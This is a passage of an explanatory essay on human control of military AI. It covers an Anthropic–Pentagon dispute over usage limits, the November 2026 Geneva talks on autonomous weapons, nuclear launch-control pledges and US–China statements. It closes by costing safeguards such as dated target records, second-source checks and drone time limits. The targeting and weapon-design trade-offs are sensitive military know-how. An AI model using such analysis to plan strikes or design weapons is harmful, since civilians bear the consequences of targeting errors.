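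Allowing "any lawful use" offers limited protection where the law has few restrictions. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, and the main restraint on them is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. Anthropic also knew its models' weaknesses better than most customers could. But a company's refusal is a weak safeguard, because a competitor can accept the contract.

Anthropic's limits would not have applied to the error at Minab even if the Pentagon had accepted them. Claude was reportedly used inside Maven, where people formally approved the strikes, so it was not a fully autonomous weapon. Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about who may remove the person who gives final approval. At Minab that person was present but had a file containing wrong information.

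### Judgment, oversight or control

Governments disagree about what to call the human role. According to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, the British armed forces work under "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The ICRC and many campaigners want "meaningful human control", which means that people understand and direct a use of force and can stop it, rather than just formally approving it.

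American officials have long preferred the word "judgment" to "control". They argue that a person can exercise good judgment in launching a homing missile that nobody can steer afterwards, and that requiring control might rule out such weapons for no benefit. That is fair for a missile aimed at a ship its user has identified. But "judgment" could also be used to excuse launching the ten drones that reportedly flew towards Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything, because someone had presumably judged that only Russian soldiers were there.

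The term "meaningful human control" is vague, as its critics say, but "appropriate" is no clearer. The demand for such control is most useful when it specifies what a person must know, since the power to cancel a missile would not have helped at Minab. If control includes understanding the target, an armed force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day needs enough people to understand all of them. That requirement would limit the pace of a campaign as well as the design of its weapons, which gives some armed forces a good reason to resist it.

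### Ban some weapons, regulate the rest

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They still have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

Most supporters of a new treaty want to ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, for instance because their effects are impossible to predict or control, and to regulate all others. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended a broad version of this approach, which would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people. For the rest, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an attack, keep the weapons away from places where civilians are present, and require people to supervise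 them and be able to switch them off.

The ICRC's rules would clearly have prohibited the reported test near Bakhmut, and would have kept a drone that selects its own target out of a city like Zaporizhzhia. They could still allow a drone to search for and attack vehicles for a few minutes over a part of the front with no civilians.

States disagree less about some of these rules than about a treaty. In 2023 the Geneva group of government experts, which works by consensus and includes Russia and the United States, adopted a non-binding report. It recommended that states, when necessary, limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation. By 2025 the experts' working draft also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The experts discussed measures against automation bias among operators and unintended bias in the software.

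Rules on biased software could help with the milk tankers that someone had labelled as fuel trucks, but not with a building that changed hands after an analyst had classified it correctly. In September 2026 the experts adopted a report on autonomous weapons that Løvold (2026) calls "heavily watered-down" in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

### The night of 20–21 November 2026

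The convention's parties met in Geneva for five days in November to decide what to do next. According to Løvold, who supports a treaty, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Russia and the United States then gradually weakened the text, and the majority made concessions, hoping to win them over.

At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the states were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation had reportedly told others that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. By 3.30 a.m. both phrases had been removed. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

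The experts will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to the legal news service Jurist, states will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the experts have drafted it. Any state can then block a binding version.

Russia argued that the existing law of war already governs autonomous weapons. In an earlier paper it had said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Most participating governments held that the existing rules were not designed for automated decisions about targets. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

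Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for meaningful human control.

### Does existing law suffice?

Russia's argument against a new treaty is better than its conduct in the talks might suggest. The existing rules on distinction and precaution apply whether an attacker uses a rifle or a self-guided drone. Sending an armed drone to a petrol station in a city may well have been unlawful under these rules, and a government that ignores them may also ignore a new treaty.

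The existing rules require feasible precautions but do not limit how long a drone may search or how large an area it may cover. Each armed force decides this for itself, usually in secret. A treaty could set limits that engineers build into a weapon and lawyers check before anyone uses it. These limits would matter most for armed forces that want to comply, because the Americans could not tell from the duty to verify alone how old a target record could be.

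The argument that existing law is enough is reasonable regarding what the law prohibits, but weak regarding how people should apply it to a weapon that chooses its targets later. Specific limits would be useful even if they were voluntary. Making them binding would add legal and political pressure but would not guarantee compliance.

Løvold thinks that states serious about new rules will now have to pursue them outside the convention. A group of willing states took this route for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which neither Russia nor the United States joined. Willing states could probably agree on much stronger rules for autonomous weapons this way than the Geneva experts will. But Russia, which has apparently used such weapons in Ukraine, would have no obligation to follow them.

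The Geneva mandate is also limited to autonomous weapons, so even a strong protocol might not cover decision-support software. It could apply to drones in Ukraine and to air defences in automatic mode. It would not cover Lavender's misidentification of people or the outdated American record of a school unless the drafters widened its scope.

### Nuclear weapons and the US–China statements

Nuclear-armed states have found it easier to make promises about nuclear weapons, perhaps because none of them wants a machine to start a nuclear war. In a joint 2022 paper, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 affected the information officers received, not their authority to decide.

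On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but they signed no treaty and set up no way to check compliance. The wording is narrower than that of 2022 because it would allow a government to leave the launch order to a president while software produces the warning on which the president acts.

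The June 2026 memorandum rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on national security AI and associated guidance, which had included a rule on human control of nuclear decisions. The United States made similar promises elsewhere, so the rescission doesn't show that American policy has changed. The Senate's draft bill would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

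Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026, but the evidence for what they agreed varies in quality. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a broad phrase about AI in general. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

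The most specific claim, and the least well documented, is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Until both governments publish the same wording, it is best to treat Bessent's remark as a report of a conversation. Even a written agreement might change little, because an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds would still count as involved.

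### What practical safeguards would cost

Armed forces can adopt more modest measures without a treaty. The four below deal with different failures, so one can't replace another.

| Measure | Wrong inputs it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dated target records | Out-of-date entries | Analysts' time |
| A second source before attack | Out-of-date entries, wrong labels, misread images and some decoys | Delay, and some real targets escape |
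| Time and area limits | Facts that change after launch, and some false positions | Shorter reach, so more weapons per target |
| Incident hotline | None before the attack, but it can correct the victim's belief afterwards | Embarrassment, and disclosure of some secrets |

Recording when each site was last checked, and rechecking it regularly, costs far less than a war. Suppose a targeting database holds 20,000 sites and 1% of them change their use each year. If nobody checks them for ten years, about 1,900 entries will be wrong. If analysts recheck half the sites each year, so that each is checked every two years, only about 200 will be wrong at any time. At half an hour per check, this takes 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time analysts. Checking every site annually would halve the errors to about 100 and double the work.

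The date must be that of the newest independent evidence of how the site is used. If each review of the Minab site had reset the date, the record would have looked current. An expired date, like a software warning, should keep a target off the strike list until a named person has resolved the doubt.

Requiring a second source catches the widest range of errors, but how serious the drawbacks are depends on the target. On a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets, 20 are wrong. Independent evidence is available for 900, and it exposes all 18 wrong targets among them. Refusing to strike the other 100 would prevent the last two wrong strikes but would also spare 98 real targets. This is usually acceptable for fixed sites, because staff can keep looking for evidence, but an armed force might reasonably make an exception for a launcher about to fire. An air defence crew with a minute to decide can use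 a second source only if it was connected in advance.

Time limits matter most for weapons that nobody can recall. If a drone's search is cut from 20 minutes to five, a civilian car can cover only a quarter of the distance during the search, so the area from which it could arrive is about one-sixteenth as large. The shorter limit also gives the drone less time to find its target, so more drones will come down without attacking anything.

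Makers should build in a timer as well as an area limit, because a timer works even when the drone cannot determine its position. Neither limit helps when the operators choose a bad area, as they did in Zaporizhzhia.

A hotline might prevent retaliation for a mistaken attack, though it can't prevent the attack itself. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel costs little to run, but the attacker has to discover the error quickly and be willing to admit it. After the Minab attack, the American president instead publicly suggested that Iran was to blame.

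An admission is more convincing if the side making it also makes a sacrifice, such as pausing its attacks or sharing the records behind its choice of target. Even then, a call takes minutes, which is too long once two ships' automatic defences are firing at each other.
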